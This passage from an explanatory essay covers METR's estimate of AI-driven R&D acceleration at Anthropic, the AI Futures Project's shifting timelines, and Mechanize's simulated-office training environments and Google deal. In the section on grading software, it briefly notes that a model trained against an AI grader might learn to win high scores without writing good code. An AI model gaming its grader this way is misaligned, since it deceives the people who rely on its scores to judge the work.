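METR published a much higher estimate in November, after spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, and said other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models.

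Outsiders cannot check the main evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which counts against Erdil's case. But according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

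None of this shows acceleration without more computing power. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, but labs also use compute to run experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company with more productive researchers has a strong incentive to give them more experimental compute. Allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

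Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45.

Doubling both inputs doubles the pace, but doubling the pace with labour alone takes 3.5 times as much labour. The choice of formula matters because this one sets no limit on how far labour can raise the pace, unlike the example in which thinking and waiting each take half a month.

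Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* describes Anthropic and OpenAI as adding computing power faster than the world as a whole, where AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months. Erdil's 10 percent estimate allows some growth in chips, since world capacity at that rate rises by only about a third in three months. But the observed speedup is much too small. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling Anthropic's overall pace would require software progress perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Greenblatt's formula requires 66 times as much labour for a tenfold speedup on fixed chips.

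### How the forecasts have moved

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, repeatedly revised its forecasts in 2026. Its milestones are easier to reach than Erdil's full automation, though the last one in the table is nearly as hard.

| Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | An AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI: late 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 (Eli Lifland) |
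| April 2026 | The same milestone: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier dates overall; Kokotajlo gives even odds that AI can replace the best human AI researchers before 2029 |
| November 2026 | AI can replace the best human AI researchers: likely in 2027. AI can automate all white-collar work: 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The April revision reflected faster progress in programming. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo cut their estimates of how long METR's time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4.5 and 4 months respectively. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and reduced his estimate of the time horizon AI would need to replace programmers from three years to one. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added forecasts based on AI companies'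 revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers.

METR's assessment of Anthropic was the biggest reason for the November revision. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI has made its own progress 1.7 times as fast, about five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. Progress on the scenario's measurable predictions had been at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace in February and 75 percent in July, according to Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

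If Tadepalli is right, the speedup from AI is at most about 1.5 times, and the November forecast loses some of its support. By one of the group's simpler extrapolations, the recent pace alone would still bring AI that can replace the best researchers by the end of 2027. But that pace may depend on rapid growth in computing power, which Epoch AI expects could slow within a few years, once the leading labs use a much larger share of the world's chips.

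Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls a fourfold speedup of Anthropic's staff very unlikely, but says Greenblatt would radically shorten his timelines if he believed it had happened. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up overall progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

Cotra thinks researchers would have to become 4 to 9 times as fast to double Anthropic's overall pace, and perhaps 10 times as fast to keep it doubled as easy improvements run out. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times. Cotra's estimate would meet Greenblatt's condition for much shorter timelines, but it assumes that AI labour produced the acceleration. If extra experimental compute contributed as much as Tadepalli argues, researchers may not have become even four times as fast.

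## Why did forecasters who expected decades found a company to automate work?

Erdil, Besiroglu and Barnett announced Mechanize on 17 April 2025. They wanted to automate work as soon as possible, though Erdil expected this to happen around 2045. The founders thought AI lacked abilities that a company could help supply, which helps reconcile the forecast with their decision to start one.

### What Mechanize set out to make

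In their announcement, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) described simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data that would let AI learn whole jobs. AI would have to use a computer, work with others, adjust its plans when interrupted, and finish long tasks with no clear measure of success. The founders considered current models unreliable and unable to follow a long-term plan "without going off the rails". They also thought the models were poor at handling long inputs, acting independently, and combining text with images and sound.

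They also bet that most of AI's value would come from automating ordinary work rather than from "geniuses in a data center". The phrase echoes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had imagined AI as a country of geniuses solving hard scientific problems. The bet fits Erdil's doubts about a software-only singularity, in which AI would do AI research and quickly improve itself until it could do any job. If that happened, nobody would need to build simulated workplaces, such as an accounts department, to train it.

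The founders called the potential market "absurdly large", citing wages of about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. Those totals include the wages of nurses, builders and farmers. Training AI in simulated offices prepares it only for computer work, which Erdil had valued at $20 trillion, a third of the world figure. A company that sells training material would collect only a small part of that.

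### How a model learns in a simulated office

Mechanize's main product is the reinforcement learning (RL) environment, a simulated task setting with automatic grading, used to train AI by reward. The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents* describes environments that copy email inboxes, chat programs, code editors and browsers, and quotes Besiroglu comparing the work to "creating a very boring video game".

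Suppose a model must correct a customer's invoice. The environment contains a written instruction, a fake inbox and a fake accounting program. The model reads the customer's complaint, looks up the order, changes the price and emails a new invoice. A grading program then checks that the amount is right, the email went to the right customer and the other accounts are unchanged. If everything passes, the model gets a reward. The model attempts the task many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat the choices from its successful attempts.

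In reinforcement learning, a model that fails every attempt has no success to learn from. *How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) therefore proposed training the model first on data from professionals doing the work, so that it succeeds at least some of the time, and then improving it with reinforcement learning.

The invoice is easy to grade because the designer knows the right answer in advance. It is much harder to write a program that can check whether the email would calm an angry customer, or whether the model should have phoned first.

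Software presents the same difficulty. A grader can run tests on code, but Erdil and colleagues pointed out that it is far harder to judge whether the code will be easy to maintain, whether an early decision will limit the project later, or whether the model has correctly interpreted a customer's vague requirements. Some of these faults take months to appear. Another AI model could do the grading, but the model in training might then learn to get high scores from the grader instead of writing good software.

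*Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mechanize began with software because programs can grade code. The company still named software engineering as its focus in August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026). Starting there was sensible, but it postponed much of the messy work that the founders had promised to simulate.

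### Weak agents as a data problem

In May 2025 the founders wrote that AI models were already better than most software engineers at narrow coding tasks, yet engineers had to supervise them closely. The founders accepted that the human brain learns much more efficiently than AI, but they thought the right data would be enough, without the fundamentally different design that some sceptics conclude AI needs.

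The founders compared trying to automate work with today's data to training GPT-4 on all the text available in 1980. Even with enough computing power, that would have failed because there was too little text. By the 2020s, the internet had supplied enough text for models to master language, but not enough to make them dependable at jobs.

Existing RL environments were too limited to teach models general skills. The founders compared training in them to learning software engineering without internet access or standard tools, and without ever working with more than two people at once. Models trained on such a narrow set of tasks did well at them but poorly at others. The founders expected richer and more varied environments to produce general skills, and eventually models that could learn on the job from their own successes and failures.

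Language models are a reasonable precedent, since training on huge amounts of text gave them abilities nobody had taught them directly. The improvement in coding agents in late 2025, which 80,000 Hours credits to more data and computing power, also fits. But the text used to train language models was already on the internet, whereas someone has to build every simulated office and its grader. If skills learned in one office don't carry over to others, the work grows with the number of jobs. The founders also had a commercial reason to favour this diagnosis, because they were selling the data.

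### Would software engineers be first or last?

Erdil and colleagues predicted that AI would "soon" write the vast majority of code, without giving a date. They did not expect most engineers to lose their jobs straight away. Compilers, the programs that translate readable code into machine instructions, already produce nearly all machine code. A few lines of code can now add a web feature that took a lot of custom code in 2000. The number of software engineers still grew over those 25 years. The founders expected engineers to spend more time planning features, testing and coordinating teams, and thought software engineering might be one of the last white-collar jobs that AI fully automates.

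That last prediction depends heavily on how the founders defined full automation. They would count software engineering as fully automated only when technology companies no longer needed anyone with software expertise. They thought this would require AI that could take on nearly every responsibility a person can have at a computer. By that standard, the profession must outlast most other remote jobs, even if the people who now write code for a living lose their jobs.

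The history of compilers is not very reassuring for those people. If AI lets each engineer produce ten times as much software, employment holds steady only if customers want ten times as much. Demand kept up with better tools over 25 years, but it might not if the same change happened in three years.

By 2026, AI agents could handle substantial programming projects but still failed many of OpenAI's complex coding tasks. This supports the founders' distinction but does not settle how many engineers companies will employ once AI does most of the coding.

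### How the company fits the forecasts

If models mainly lack training data, then full automation is partly held up because no one has produced that data yet. A company that produces it can sell it and also bring full automation sooner. The company doesn't have to wait 20 years for customers either, because AI labs will pay for better performance on particular tasks long before AI can do every job.

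The business also did not depend on Erdil's timeline, since Barnett expected rapid economic growth at least 20 years sooner and still founded the company with him. The bet on ordinary work mattered more than the timeline. Someone who expected AI to teach itself every job by 2028 would have had less reason to start Mechanize, because its products might soon have become obsolete.

The view that AI lacks the right data is harder to reconcile with Besiroglu's count of missing abilities, which linked each new ability to a huge rise in computing power. If a small company can supply an important part of what is missing, some abilities could arrive with much less additional computing power. The founders might answer that AI needs both data and computing power. They described reinforcement learning as a way to turn computing power into better performance at work, but it needs suitable environments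 to do that.

Under this answer, the date of full automation still depends on how quickly people build environments. In May 2025 the founders thought a shortage of realistic environments would soon hold AI back severely, and they made ending that shortage their immediate goal. If they and their competitors succeeded, past progress would be a poor guide to the next few years. But the founders did not estimate how much sooner this would bring full automation.

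Mechanize itself probably has little effect on when jobs are automated, since other companies are doing similar work. One of them, Plato, raised $16 million to build simulated jobs for AI agents (Stanciuc 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). Its backers include Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division.

### The claim that full automation is inevitable

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argued that people cannot choose to have AI that assists workers without replacing them, as many hope to. In their view, AI that replaces workers will come anyway, and people can only decide whether to hasten it or wait for others to build it.

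The founders' argument starts with the claim that inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible, no matter who makes them. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Two engineers, one British and one German, ran the first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. The founders also cited the Aztecs and the Spanish, who had developed irrigation, street grids, currency and professional armies without any contact.

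They then considered technologies that people have restricted. Countries can give up nuclear power because coal, gas and dams also produce electricity. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. The founders thought human cloning was a real exception, but a weak one, because it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage.

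Full automation would give an advantage much sooner. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, but a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with no one there. Barnett and colleagues expected the same of almost every job, and so expected companies and countries that kept using human workers to fall behind.

The historical examples are good evidence that a useful invention rarely depends on one person, but much weaker evidence that society cannot influence when a technology arrives or how people use it. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although many more could build them. The founders accepted that delay and regulation may be possible. A ten-year delay could matter a great deal to people who want time to prepare, even if the outcome never changes.

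The examples also weaken the case for Mechanize. If rivals usually make the same discovery within a month or a year, the founders' efforts will hasten full automation very little. They can claim a large benefit from hastening it only if their work changes the date substantially, and then they cannot excuse any harm by saying that someone else would have done the same.

Whether to hasten automation therefore depends on whether it would be good, and the founders spent much less time on that question. They predicted great material abundance, longer lives and perhaps an end to chronic pain. They thought these benefits would probably far exceed the costs, but did not describe the costs or discuss the danger of losing control of advanced AI. The $60 trillion they presented as a market is also the income of the world's workers. They did not explain, in the announcement or in October, how those workers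 would get a share of the abundance once nobody needed to pay them.

### Criticism and conflicts of interest

The launch drew immediate criticism from people who worry about the dangers of AI. Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, accused the founders of betrayal. Mowshowitz thought the company followed from the founders' beliefs, which he disputed. On that view, asking whether AI will arrive slowly and safely is more useful than asking whether the founders were inconsistent.

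Critics also questioned whether Epoch AI was independent. Mechanize's founders had studied which abilities AI lacked while at Epoch AI, and their new company set out to sell training for those abilities. Research meant to help the public understand AI progress can therefore also help a company speed it up, which is a reasonable concern for anyone who supported Epoch AI in the hope of making AI safer. The overlap does not show that Epoch AI's findings were biased.

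The founders' interests could have biased their forecasts in either direction. A startup can raise money more easily if investors expect quick results, which gives founders a reason to predict short timelines. But simulated offices stay useful for longer if the transition is slow and broad, and speeding up AI seems less reckless if society will have decades to adapt. Erdil's interest in the company probably didn't cause his long forecast, because his 2023 forecast was even longer.

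Patel was one of the company's first investors, but he still challenged his guests on timelines, arguing for earlier dates than they did. His stake is a better reason to be cautious about how he treated the company itself than about how he handled timelines.

### The deal with Google

Earlier in 2026, Mechanize announced that it had raised $9.1 million at a $500 million valuation, which means it sold less than 2 percent of the company. Dina names among the backers Patel, Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the code-sharing site GitHub, and Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe.

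In August Business Insider reported that Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion, three times that valuation. Mechanize then had about 35 people. Dina writes that Google would hire some of them and license the company's technology non-exclusively, so Mechanize could still license it to others. Google had good reason to want help, since SiliconANGLE notes that its coding agents had a weaker reputation than Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, described wider trouble at its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind.

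Google had completed the deal by 12 September, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese report based on Business Insider. Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile showed that he had joined Google DeepMind in August, and more than ten Mechanize engineers reportedly moved there too. Guive Assadi became chief executive of Mechanize, which expected to continue its other business. IT之家 writes that the company lost its founding team, but the only founder it names as joining Google is Besiroglu. It reports that $1.5 billion was discussed earlier, so the final price may have been different.

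A price anywhere near that would support the founders' claim that good training environments were scarce and valuable. But it would not show that Mechanize had found a way to teach AI office work other than coding, because Google wanted its help with coding, the easiest work to grade.
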